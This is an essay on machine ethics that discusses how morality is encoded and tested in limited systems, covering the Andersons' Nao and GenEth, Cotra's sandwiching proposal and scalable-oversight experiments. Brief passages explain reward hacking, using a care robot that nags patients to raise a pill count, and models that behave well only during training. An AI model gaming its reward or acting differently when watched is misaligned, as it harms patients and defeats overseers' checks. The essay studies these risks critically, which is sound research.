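# Testing methods of encoding human morality in machines on limited systems

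## What encoding morality means and what makes a system limited

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to build artificial moral agents, which are machines or programs that take moral considerations into account when they act. It starts from moral norms, the standards of right or wrong conduct that people hold each other to, such as not deceiving a patient. Encoding these norms means putting them into a form that a machine's decisions depend on, such as rules, scores, rewards, trained judgement or written principles. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, describes a field that relied mostly on logic in the early 2000s, has recently taken up learning methods, and has mostly tested its designs on small prototypes and toy examples. Much of what researchers know about encoding morality therefore comes from limited systems, whose domain, autonomy or capability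 is restricted so that people can see and correct their mistakes.

### A patient who refuses medicine

*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a humanoid robot called Nao that finds a patient, brings a medicine and reminds the patient to take it. If the patient refuses, Nao has only a few options. It can repeat the reminder immediately or later, accept the refusal, or e-mail an overseer, typically a physician.

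Even with so few options, the designer has to decide whose norms the robot will follow. The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, used three duties: to benefit the patient, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* traces these duties to a standard medical ethics textbook by Beauchamp and Childress. The physician then enters when the patient should take the drug, how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much good the drug does and how soon that benefit would be lost. The patient therefore supplies neither the norms, which come from the medical profession, nor the numbers.

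Patients might choose differently. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) reports what elder-care residents, relatives and staff thought about a resident who ignores a robot's reminder to attend therapy. All the groups put the resident's autonomy above care. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide", though another respondent put safety first in a case where staff could not find the resident afterwards. These answers suggest that a robot built on a doctor's estimates of harm could override people more often than those around it would accept. They don't settle what Nao should do, because skipping a therapy session is usually less dangerous than skipping a heart drug.

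The designer also has to choose how to represent the norms and how to resolve conflicts between them. The Andersons gave a learning algorithm cases in which humans had already determined the right decision, and the algorithm derived a general principle from them. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The learning happens at the design stage, and the programmers then build the finished principle into the robot. At the bedside, Nao keeps recalculating how far each duty is satisfied or violated. It reminds the patient once the principle favours doing so, and contacts the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

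Testing whether a machine's encoded morality works is difficult. The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* suggests comparing a robot's decisions with human ones or asking the robot to justify them. Moor prefers justifications because people often disagree about the right answer. He also distinguishes between whether a robot is competent to make a decision and whether it should be allowed to. A robot might be able to choose someone's next meal well, but she could still reasonably want to choose it herself.

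Dennis and colleagues also distinguish moral judgements from moral decisions. A chatbot makes a moral judgement when it classifies revenge pornography as wrong. It makes a moral decision when a user asks for some and it refuses, despite being able to produce it. Tests of language models have mostly measured judgement. Advising also differs from acting, because an act that would be right for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances. A program's correct answer about whether a nurse should press a patient to take a pill therefore doesn't show that the program would behave well in the nurse's place.

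### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach set out the usual division of designs in *Artificial morality* (2005).

- **Top-down** designs start from a stated moral theory or a set of rules. An example is the care robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposed assistant for diabetic patients in rehabilitation whose behaviour must stay within nine written rules.
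- **Bottom-up** designs learn moral behaviour from examples or experience, as when Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on described acts, such as killing one person to save many, so that it would sort acceptable acts from unacceptable ones.
- **Hybrid** designs fix some values in advance and leave the rest to learning. Nao fits here, since people chose its three duties and an algorithm worked out from cases when one duty outweighs another.

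In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik object to top-down designs because rules can't anticipate every situation. Their objection to bottom-up designs is that "we have no control over what the agent learns". That seems too strong, because designers choose the examples the system learns from. But different patterns can fit the same examples equally well, and designers may not find out which one the system learned until it handles a new case.

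### Two ways of grading moral machines

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen place technologies along two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Ethical sensitivity is how far morally relevant facts affect what it does. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but hardly any ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program the Andersons built for teaching medical ethics, is sensitive to moral considerations but takes no action.

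Wallach and Allen distinguish three stages that systems reach as they move up both axes. Under operational morality, the designers foresee the situations the system will meet and build in the responses, so the moral significance of what it does lies with the people who design and use it. Under functional morality, the system itself assesses the morally relevant features of a situation and responds to them, including in situations nobody programmed it for. The third stage is full moral agency, which normal adult humans have.

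Whether a system is limited depends on its surroundings as well as on the machine. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, Wallach said that operational morality works in closed contexts, where designers can often anticipate the challenges. Problems arise when systems move into more open settings, or become so complicated that their designers can't predict what they will do.

Moor's scheme has four kinds of agent:

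- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His examples include a watch that helps its owner to be on time, and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of child riders.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cockpit alarm that warns of a collision.
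- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will.

Moor thought machine ethics should aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ethical agents are too ambitious a goal and implicit ones are too modest.

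The two schemes overlap but measure different things. Moor sorts agents by how ethics figures in their workings and has no separate scale for autonomy. He could count a program that only gives advice as an explicit ethical agent, while Wallach and Allen would place it low on their autonomy axis. Their axes are continuous, whereas Moor names distinct kinds. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), however, he concedes that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

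The pill robot can receive very different labels. A Yale Scientific article about Wallach's work gives a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication as an example of operational morality, because the designers can foresee the refusal and program a response. Yet Nao represents its duties and weighs them against each other, which sounds like Moor's explicit agent, though it doesn't handle the variety of situations that Moor asks for. Vishwanath and Slavkovik apply the labels even more generously, counting the vision systems of self-driving cars as functional moral agents. Readers therefore learn little about a machine from a label like "functional" or "explicit" unless they also know what range of situations it can handle.

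### Three ways to be limited

People often call a system limited as if that were one property. It is more useful to treat it as three.

*Domain* is the range of situations a system deals with. *Autonomy* has the same meaning as on Wallach and Allen's axis. *Capability* is how hard and how varied the tasks are that a system can complete. Narrowing a system's domain doesn't change its capability. For example, a hospital could use a very capable language model only to draft discharge letters.

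A program that matches kidney donors to patients has a very narrow domain. Given a pool of patients, each with a willing donor whose kidney is unsuitable, it searches for swaps that would let as many of them as possible have a transplant. It can handle far more combinations than a person could work through by hand, but it can do nothing else. Its autonomy depends on how hospitals use it rather than on its code. Autonomy is low if doctors review every proposed match, and would be high if the program's output went straight into the surgical schedule.

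A chat model without tools is nearly the reverse case. Its domain is almost anything that people can write about, and its capability may be very high, but it can only produce text, which a person then acts on or ignores. This limit matters, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Dennis and colleagues note that vulnerable people have already come to harm through chatbots' advice. A developer can also easily remove the limit by giving the same model access to e-mail and a payment account, which greatly increases its autonomy without any change in its training. An agentic evaluation, in which a model uses tools and takes several steps by itself, can reveal behaviour that question-and-answer tests don't.

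Small language models used for research have weak capability and a broad domain. They respond to prompts on any subject, often badly. Researchers can train many copies cheaply and compare them, and can give a model as much autonomy as they like inside a simulated world where its mistakes do no harm. A robot vacuum cleaner is also not very capable, but its domain is narrow. It drives around an empty flat without anyone approving its turns, so nobody is there to stop it from vacuuming up a ladybird on the carpet.

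These differences affect what a successful test means. Researchers say that a method or trained behaviour transfers when it worked in one setting and also works in another. Nao's principle, tested on one kind of refusal, would need to transfer to a wider domain before it could be used to run a whole care home. A chat model that gives good moral advice would need to behave well with more autonomy before anyone should let it act on that advice. There is no obvious reason why success at one kind of transfer should predict success at the other. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that the wider domain is reachable, concluding that artificial agents are unlikely to become fully competent morally but may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality.

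### Machine ethics and AI alignment

Many people who now work on the behaviour of language models would say they work on AI alignment, not machine ethics. Vishwanath and Slavkovik distinguish the two fields by their aims. Machine ethics tries to give machines the ability to make ethical decisions, and usually takes its standards from moral philosophy. Alignment tries to make AI systems behave as humans intend, or in line with shared human values. Because people disagree about moral theory, alignment researchers tend to borrow from political philosophy and ask which principles people with different beliefs could all accept.

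A system can meet one of these aims and fail another. A system that carries out a cruel instruction does what its user intended, but machine ethicists would not call it a success. A machine could also follow Kant's ethics exactly and still act in ways that horrify the people who live with it.

In practice, machine ethics and value alignment overlap when the human values in question are moral ones. Wallach recalls hearing the computer scientist Stuart Russell use the term "value alignment" for the first time, to describe the idea that machines could learn human values by observing how people behave. Wallach told him it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine ethics, but Russell did not know what he meant. They later ran a joint project. The two fields' methods now overlap enough that the name a researcher uses is a weak guide to what they do.

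### Reward, fine-tuning and distribution shift

Both fields rely on some vocabulary from machine learning, and the pill robot can illustrate it.

A reward is a number that scores what a learning system does, and training adjusts the system to increase it. Suppose designers gave a care robot one point each time a patient swallowed a pill. Training would favour whatever raised the count, which might well include reminding a reluctant patient every five minutes, because the reward doesn't account for the patient's right to refuse. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models, the reward comes from human evaluators' preferences between alternative answers.

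Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand conversations in which nurses handled refusals well. The model would keep most of its general knowledge but answer patients more like the nurses did.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it later meets. The Andersons reasonably began by assuming that Nao's patient was a mentally competent adult. But designers also want robots to help people with dementia manage their medication, as in the 2025 project *Assist-As-Needed*. When a person with dementia refuses medication, the refusal may be a considered choice or may come from confusion, and a principle drawn from competent patients can't be used to tell which. None of the inputs that the Andersons list for Nao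 concerns the patient's competence, so the robot would go on weighing the same three duties in the same way.

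## The case for starting with limited systems

People propose starting with limited systems roughly because a gap like the one in Nao's inputs is easier to find and repair in a robot that only brings pills than in one that runs a ward. They claim that a limited system with some moral norms built in is worth having for its own sake, and that building it teaches designers something about later systems with wider domains, more autonomy or more capability.

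These claims need different evidence, because a robot could be very useful even if its designers learned almost nothing from it about its successors. A hospital could settle the first claim on its own wards by comparing the robot with a simpler device. The second requires evidence that what worked or failed in the robot also worked or failed in a more advanced system.

### Machines that already make morally important choices

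Wallach and Allen based their argument on machines that already existed. Looking back on *Moral Machines* in a Carnegie Council podcast, Wallach said that machines whose behaviour programmers couldn't always predict would need at least a rudimentary ability to make moral decisions. Allen compared these machines with small children, whom adults watch closely, whereas many machines now act without anyone checking each decision.

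The best-known reply, van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), distinguishes between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. Their example is Corti, a program that analyzes the breathing and speech of emergency callers for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision. They conclude that we don't have to give machines moral roles, however many we use in hospitals.

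That seems right, but the pill robot's response to a refusal still always reflects somebody's norms. The designers could have it report every refusal to a nurse and leave the decision to her. This rule has a moral drawback too, since some patients would not want every refusal reported. So Wallach and Allen's argument shows that designers of such machines have to think about moral norms, but not that the machine itself should weigh them. In their terms, it makes a better case for operational morality than for functional morality.

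### Is safety engineering enough?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think much of what machine ethicists want is ordinary safety. Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody suggests giving either moral reasoning. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where it operates. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this does no harm because it only plays Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that calling a robot "moral" invites users to believe it cares about them.

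The AlphaGo example is an argument for limited domains, so those who use it agree with the Andersons about more than it first appears, though they disagree about what should be built into the machine.

A guard on a mower works because almost nobody has a good reason to touch the moving blade. But a patient may have a good reason to refuse medicine, and pressing her harder protects her health at the expense of her freedom to decide. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that ethics can't be reduced to safety, and one of their examples shows why. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser detects alcohol and stops the engine from starting. They offer this as a warning against machines that overrule people. But the breathalyser is a safety feature that does no moral reasoning, so the case also counts against relying on safety engineering alone.

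A breathalyser with moral reasoning wouldn't necessarily do better. It would have to recognise an emergency, and drivers could learn to fake one. A telephone line to a human operator might be the best solution. Anyone who wants to sell a machine that reasons about norms should have to show that it works better than such cheap alternatives, and the general arguments for machine ethics can't show that.

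The philosopher Deborah Johnson made a related criticism of *Moral Machines*. She asked why Allen and Wallach concentrated on autonomous machines, when people set the machines' tasks and could design the whole arrangement of humans and machines to reach acceptable decisions. They told the Carnegie Council audience that they took this criticism more seriously than any other. Both have since worked more on collaboration between people and machines. Allen still wants better machines, but he thinks their designers and users need to understand much more clearly what the machines can't do.

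Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics study the issues. Their proposal mainly targets commercial products, so it is compatible with testing how a method fails in a prototype that nobody depends on.

### Agreement inside one profession

The Andersons' method needs cases whose right answers people already accept, so it matters whether people agree more about right conduct within one profession than about morality in general. They plausibly do in medicine, where doctors share training, codes of conduct and a long record of discussed cases. People can also agree about cases without agreeing about theory. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that jurors can tell whether someone was negligent, though he thinks no general criteria of negligence exist for them to apply.

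But the agreement of people outside a profession counts too. As the elder-care study suggested, residents and their relatives may give autonomy more weight than a physician would. Even narrow questions can divide people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an old man at home who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, and they think it is unclear whether a good robot would fetch it.

Professional agreement gives designers a standard to test against, which lends some support to building useful systems in limited domains. But it may also be a reason to doubt that the same methods will work in later, broader systems. If agreement is unusually high in medicine, a method that relies on agreed cases will have less to learn from as its domain widens. Designers who succeed with doctors' decisions should expect more trouble with a general household assistant.

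### Whether mistakes stay cheap

Supporters of limited systems expect errors to do little harm and to be easy to see and reverse. Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that judges acts described in a sentence, partly supports this. Allen says that users soon found that Delphi condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children and accepted genocide to save a certain number of people. Its developers added disclaimers within weeks. Delphi could only produce text, so the sillier answers did little damage. But it also gave racist and sexist answers in public, which Allen thinks was easy to foresee from earlier chatbots.

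Errors are harder to see when people adapt to the machine. Allen describes a Google game in which players drew objects for a program to identify. The program didn't learn during the game, but it showed players other people's drawings that it had recognised. A friend of his started drawing like them and was impressed that the program seemed to improve. Nurses could adapt to a care robot in the same way, by steering patients towards the answers it handles well, and its record would then improve even though the robot hadn't changed.

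The harm a moral error causes also depends on how many machines share it. Most people's moral mistakes affect those around them, whereas a manufacturer can install one rule in thousands of machines. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave et al., 2019) warns that programmers could unintentionally spread their own group's values this way, which it calls value imperialism. A small trial prevents this, at least until someone scales it up, but keeping a robot's domain narrow does not.

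### What building a machine reveals about moral theory

The computer scientist James Gips hoped in 1994 that programming ethical theories would expose the assumptions built into them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this wouldn't teach us much about human morality, because emotion, circumstance and evolutionary history shape people's judgements more than theories do. That is a fair point about psychology, but Gips also hoped to learn about the theories themselves, which can have gaps whether or not anyone reasons with them.

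Cave et al. describe one such gap, conflicts between values, in mathematical terms. If all values reduce to one, possible actions have a total ordering, meaning that for any two actions, either one is better or they are equally good. If values are plural, the ordering may be only partial, with some pairs of actions left unranked. Suppose that respecting a refusal and preventing a moderate harm are such a pair. A philosopher can call the dilemma irresolvable, but a robot has to do something, even if that means waiting, so its designer must add a tie-breaking rule that the theory doesn't supply.

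Allen had a similar experience around 2000, while writing about artificial moral agents with the ethicist Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. They quickly found ethical theory too abstract to give a designer concrete advice. This supports Gips, though it also suggests that people can find some gaps by planning a machine carefully before they build it. Working code probably helps most with details, such as discovering that two duties need a common scale. None of this requires the finished machine to be useful or to resemble later machines.

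### Cotra's proposal to practise on existing models

Ajeya Cotra made the most developed case that research improves faster with feedback from real systems in a 2021 proposal, which she wrote in a personal capacity while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. She suggested aligning "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that already are, or could be, better than some group of people at a particular task. Her example was GPT-3, a language model trained on far more medical writing than any layperson reads. When asked about a symptom, however, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. The challenge was to get the model's best advice when the people supervising it knew less about medicine than it had learned.

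Cotra wanted tasks with no simple automatic score, such as giving advice or summarising. She excluded making the model bigger because the aim was to draw out abilities it already had. Her main experimental design, "sandwiching", places a model between people who are worse at a task than it is and experts who are better. The less able group tries to train the model to the standard the experts would have reached.

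She thought this work would teach researchers practical lessons about choosing and training human judges, wording questions for them and combining their answers. Researchers could also test theoretical proposals for supervising much stronger systems, and might run into serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Better-supervised models would also help more with the next round of research. To the objection that companies would do this work anyway, she replied that sandwiching means deliberately not using the best available supervisors, which makes little commercial sense. She was less confident about models that behave well only during training, though she expected milder versions of that problem to appear first.

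*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of scalable oversight, which is supervision that stays reliable when a system outperforms its supervisors. In the paper's full version of sandwiching, non-experts keep adjusting a model until they are convinced it performs well. Experts then compare it with a model aligned under expert supervision. Researchers repeat this with different techniques until, ideally, the non-experts succeed on their first attempt without needing the experts' verdict.

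The experiment itself was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chat model. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could not read in full in the five minutes they had. Participants using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored without it.

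These gains come from very few people. The researchers recruited five participants for each task and excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four. The design justifies the exclusion, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it leaves eight participants answering 100 questions per task. The participants also couldn't retrain the model, and the researchers used answer keys in place of experts. Bowman and colleagues regard success without retraining as nearly as informative as success in the full design. That is reasonable if the question is whether people can get correct answers from an unreliable model. The experiment provides less evidence about whether they could train the model to be reliable when they aren't there.

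*Confirmation bias* (2025), named after a human weakness that could undermine oversight, builds on this experiment with two studies that make more realistic assumptions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software design. A non-expert tries to steer a model that is writing a product's requirements, but can neither fully state what they want nor reliably check the result. An expert who took no part then evaluates the requirements. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that sandwiching could help researchers develop ethics tests in which language models, rather than humans, label the answers.

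Sandwiching is harder to apply to moral norms than to exam questions, which have an answer key, because it isn't obvious who the moral experts are. Experienced nurses or a hospital ethics committee might serve as the experts on a patient's refusal, so agreement within a profession helps researchers learn from a limited system as well as build one. There may be no group whose verdict on the fourth glass of wine everyone else should accept. Cotra's argument therefore applies most directly to moral questions that have recognised experts. On other questions, a sandwiching experiment could show that laypeople had trained a model to agree with a chosen panel, but critics could still dispute the panel.

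### When a good record becomes a risk

Cave et al. describe how step-by-step progress could go wrong. In their scenario, ethical machines first do well at easily understood tasks in care homes and schools. Because of this record, police officers and town planners delegate harder decisions to the machines. The results are good, so people hand over decisions too complex for any human to follow. By then people rarely practise moral judgement, and they might not even know what it would mean for the machines to fail.

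This story begins with the steps that supporters of limited systems recommend. The mistake is to treat a system's record on easy tasks as evidence about hard ones. If a system handled a thousand refusals by competent adults well, that would be weak evidence about how it would handle refusals by patients with dementia, but people may forget this because the record is so long.

Cave et al. also explain why human supervisors might not catch the failure. Automation hides people's lack of skill, lets their skills decay, and then returns control to them in the hardest cases. Staff who work beside a medicine robot might never learn when to press a patient, yet they would have to decide what to do when the robot couldn't handle one. They may also feel that responsibility has passed to the machine. Another worry is that machines able to reason morally might come to have interests that people must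 respect, though Cave et al. thought it unlikely that the machines of 2019 could suffer.

The case for limited systems still holds despite these risks, and Cave et al. themselves suggest restricting automated moral reasoning to low-risk contexts as one way to manage them. But because of these risks, each extension of a system's domain or autonomy needs a new test, and staff need to keep making some of the decisions themselves so that they can tell when the machine is wrong. Hospitals under pressure to save money may well skip both.

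### Dancy and Allen on principles and judgement

In 2011 Dancy and Allen argued about what such machines should learn. Allen had written in *The Future of Moral Machines* that machines able to follow moral principles were still a remote prospect. Dancy objected to making that the goal. He is a leading defender of moral particularism, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may not do so in another. He argued that a wise person picks out the appropriate response to a situation without deriving it from principles, and that machines should do the same, or at least mimic it. He added that they wouldn't need to feel regret about the duties they had to override.

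Dancy said we have "absolutely no idea" how to design a machine that follows moral principles on its own, and that we shouldn't be trying. He tentatively suggested that connectionist machines, or neural networks, might instead learn from earlier cases under guidance, much as children do. If engineers could then copy the resulting changes into another machine, they would transfer practical competence directly, which is impossible between humans.

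Allen replied that their views were closer than Dancy supposed. He regarded principles as rules of thumb that pick out features that often matter, and he doubted that any higher principle could settle conflicts between them. But he took Dancy to be saying that nobody knew how to build machines with subtle judgement and that nobody should try. Even if full moral agency was the wrong goal, Allen wrote, he would need a much more detailed account of the risks before giving up on "something more limited". Dancy answered that Allen had misread him. He was pessimistic about machines that follow principles, but he hadn't said the same about machines with judgement.

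The two men did not really disagree about limited attempts. *Machine Ethics* defines the field broadly enough to cover both their positions, since it allows a machine to have either principles or a procedure for discovering how to resolve dilemmas. The Andersons' own robot is more vulnerable to Dancy's criticism because it applies a general principle extracted from cases. If Dancy is right, a small change in circumstances could make that principle give the wrong answer. A narrow domain reduces this danger by keeping most circumstances fixed. This strengthens the case for a useful pill robot but weakens the hope of applying its principle in a wider domain.

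Engineers now routinely copy trained neural networks, so that part of Dancy's speculation has come true, but it is much less clear whether they are copying moral competence. Dancy's comparison with children also leaves open how a machine would develop morally. A child's guides correct her for years, in gradually less sheltered situations, and she eventually starts to question her guides. Dancy didn't say who would guide a machine, or how anyone would know that it no longer needed guidance.

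Allen wanted his critics to show that limited attempts were too risky, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins put the burden of proof on the builders. Who should bear that burden probably depends on who would suffer from the mistakes. Allen's position is reasonable for a laboratory prototype, but once a patient relies on a robot for her medicine, her doctors should expect the robot's makers to show that it works for patients like her.

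## Writing duties and predicted consequences into a machine

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier efforts that had given moral principles to actual robots. The Andersons scored each action against a set of duties and used an algorithm to work out which duty should prevail. A group around the roboticist Alan Winfield in Bristol programmed robots to simulate the outcome of each possible action and choose by predicted harm. Both methods are simple enough that a person can follow a single decision from start to finish.

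### How GenEth finds a principle

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which binds a person unless another duty overrides it. Ross had no formula for deciding which duty should take priority, and relied on the judgement of thoughtful people. The Andersons hoped that a program could extract a principle from such judgements.

Their first program, MedEthEx, published with Chris Armen in 2006, dealt with a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons took the right answers from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock. The resulting principle resembles Nao's, except that the worker should challenge only decisions that aren't fully autonomous, as Hooker and Kim summarise it in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine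 Ethics* (2018). The Andersons then built EthEl, a prototype that used a learned principle to guide its own actions in eldercare, and GenEth, a general tool for finding principles in any domain.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a dialogue between the program and an ethicist, which goes roughly like this:

1. The ethicist enters a case with two possible actions and names the features that matter morally, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy.
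2. The ethicist says how far each feature is present in each action. From this the program gives each action a whole number for every duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.
3. The ethicist says which action is right, going by a consensus among ethicists. The program subtracts the wrong action's numbers from the right action's.
4. The program searches for a principle that fits all the verdicts so far.
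5. A machine can then use the principle to rank its possible actions in new cases.

The fourth step uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering every example marked true and none marked false. A true example is a case with the right action placed first. GenEth makes a matching false example by swapping the two actions.

The first of the Andersons' driving cases shows how the search works. A driver changes lanes to get around an object, and the ethicist decides that the automated car should not take control from him. Leaving him in control scores 2 better on his autonomy and the same on everything else. GenEth starts with a rule that accepts any action over any other, then raises the minimum scores until the rule rejects the same case with the two actions swapped. The resulting rule prefers an action if it is no more than 1 worse for autonomy.

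In the second case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of his lane with nothing ahead of him. The ethicist wants the car to take over, which is 2 better for lane-keeping but 2 worse for autonomy. The first rule can't produce that verdict, so GenEth adds an alternative clause under which an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better for lane-keeping. It also limits the original clause to actions that are no more than 1 worse for lane-keeping. After six cases, the principle has five clauses.

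The Andersons chose this technique partly because it works with few examples, and few cases have verdicts that ethicists agree on. They had also proved that giving each duty a fixed weight could not capture how the duties interact. People can read the result, so a robot's makers can trace a choice to the clause that produced it, and the clause to the cases behind it. This is close to the kind of justification Moor wanted from ethical robots.

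But a principle can fit every case it came from and still give a very bad result in a new one. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the machine would steer the car back towards her if it took control. One clause of the driving principle favours taking control because that is better for lane-keeping, while another favours letting the driver swerve because that is better for preventing harm. The two actions rank equally, and the Andersons allow a machine to choose either action in a tie. They acknowledge that the principle rests on relatively few cases and that more would refine it. Adding this case would presumably fix this fault, but somebody has to think of it first.

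### One refused dose

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, score a robot's two options when a patient refuses a medicine and missing it would do some harm. Notifying an overseer scores 1 on the duty to minimise harm and −1 on the duty to respect autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and 1. Preventing harm matters more in this case, so the right action is to notify. The program subtracts the scores for not notifying from the scores for notifying, and gets 2 for harm (1 minus −1) and −2 for autonomy (−1 minus 1).

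From cases like this one, GenEth learned a principle for medication reminders. The robot should prefer notifying if any one of three conditions holds:

- Notifying is at least 1 better on harm.
- Notifying is at least 3 better on benefit.
- Notifying is no more than 1 worse on harm, no more than 3 worse on benefit and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

The harm difference of 2 meets the first condition, so the robot notifies the overseer.

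Hooker and Kim discuss a milder case, in which the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. Using their own numbers, they score notifying 0 for harm, 1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, and not notifying 0, −1 and 2. The table shows the results of applying the learned principle to both cases and to a third with invented scores. Each number is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

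| What the patient loses by missing the dose | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffers some harm (scores from Anderson and Anderson) | 2 | not scored | −2 | Notify |
| Loses a little comfort (scores from Hooker and Kim) | 0 | 2 | −4 | Don't notify |
| Loses a large benefit (invented scores) | 0 | 3 | −2 | Notify |

Hooker and Kim's autonomy scores lie outside the range of −1 to 1 that GenEth used for reminders. This doesn't affect the answer, because halving the scores gives a difference of −2, which still fails the third condition.

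Once notifying scores 1 better on harm, the patient's autonomy makes no difference, whereas in a weighted sum it could still change the result. In MedEthEx's dilemma, a fully autonomous refusal was final even if it led to harm, but this robot would report it. That may be defensible, because telling a nurse is different from pressing a patient to change her mind. But the elder-care residents who ranked autonomy above care might well object, and they would have to object to the whole first condition, since no autonomy score could change its result.

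A robot on a ward has more than two possible actions, so it ranks them all. Slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017) list ten things an eldercare robot can perceive, such as a low battery or a refused medication, and score six actions on seven duties. At the moment shown, reminding the patient scores 1 on honouring commitments and every other action scores −1. Looking for a task would have done the patient more good, and charging would have done more to keep the robot ready, but the principle ranks reminding first. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report using this kind of system in a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

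### Asking ethicists to mark the machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether a questioner could tell its answers from a person's. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed a version of this test in which the questioner would ask about morality. A machine could pass it while giving poor moral advice, because many humans do too.

Their paper inspired the "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and Anderson used on GenEth, which sets a higher standard for a narrower task. Testers count how often the machine chooses the action that ethicists say is preferable in a series of dilemmas, so nobody has to guess who is human.

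The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on four subjects: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. The ethicist who disagreed most with the system matched it on 75% of questions. On every question, a majority of the ethicists gave the same answer as the system.

These figures somewhat overstate the system's agreement with ethicists, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without this person, the match falls to 95 answers out of 112, or 85%. The majorities are affected more. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any one question, so six questions must have had two disagreements each. The four outside ethicists were therefore evenly split on those six, with no majority for the system's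 answer.

About 60% of the questions were also cases that GenEth had learned from, so the system was certain to reproduce the project's verdicts on them. An outsider's answer to one of these questions shows whether the outsider agrees with the verdict. Only 11 questions tested whether the principle works in new cases.

The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx began with. The Andersons point out that designers are less likely to hand such a sensitive decision to a robot. They think people will agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another, and that machines shouldn't decide matters on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may face such a situation anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. This seems right for a robot already beside the patient, because if it doesn't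 notify anyone, nobody knows about the missed dose.

Hooker and Kim also distrust the verdicts themselves, because morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions and, they argue, ethicists' intuitions are no better than anyone else's. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect because the review they cite, as they acknowledge, mostly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. But even if five ethicists agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong. Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, summarises a paper in which Gonzalo Génova and colleagues argue on related grounds that ethics is not an imitation game.

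The Andersons suggested that they could raise agreement by rewording the questions so that the ethical features stood out more. That would probably work, but it would make the test less informative, because noticing what matters in a situation is part of moral judgement. The machine never had to find the relevant features, and with the reworded questions the ethicists wouldn't have to either. A high score would then show only that the ethicists and the principle weigh a given list of features in the same way.

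The test gives modest evidence that GenEth's principles are not unusual. It doesn't show that a robot using them would behave well on a ward, where it would face situations that nobody had written up as questions.

### Robots that simulate what happens next

Winfield's group built a consequentialist robot, which judges actions by their results, rather than starting from a list of duties. Winfield gives a practical reason in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*. A robot can estimate consequences by simulating them, but it is much harder to see how to build one around duties or virtues.

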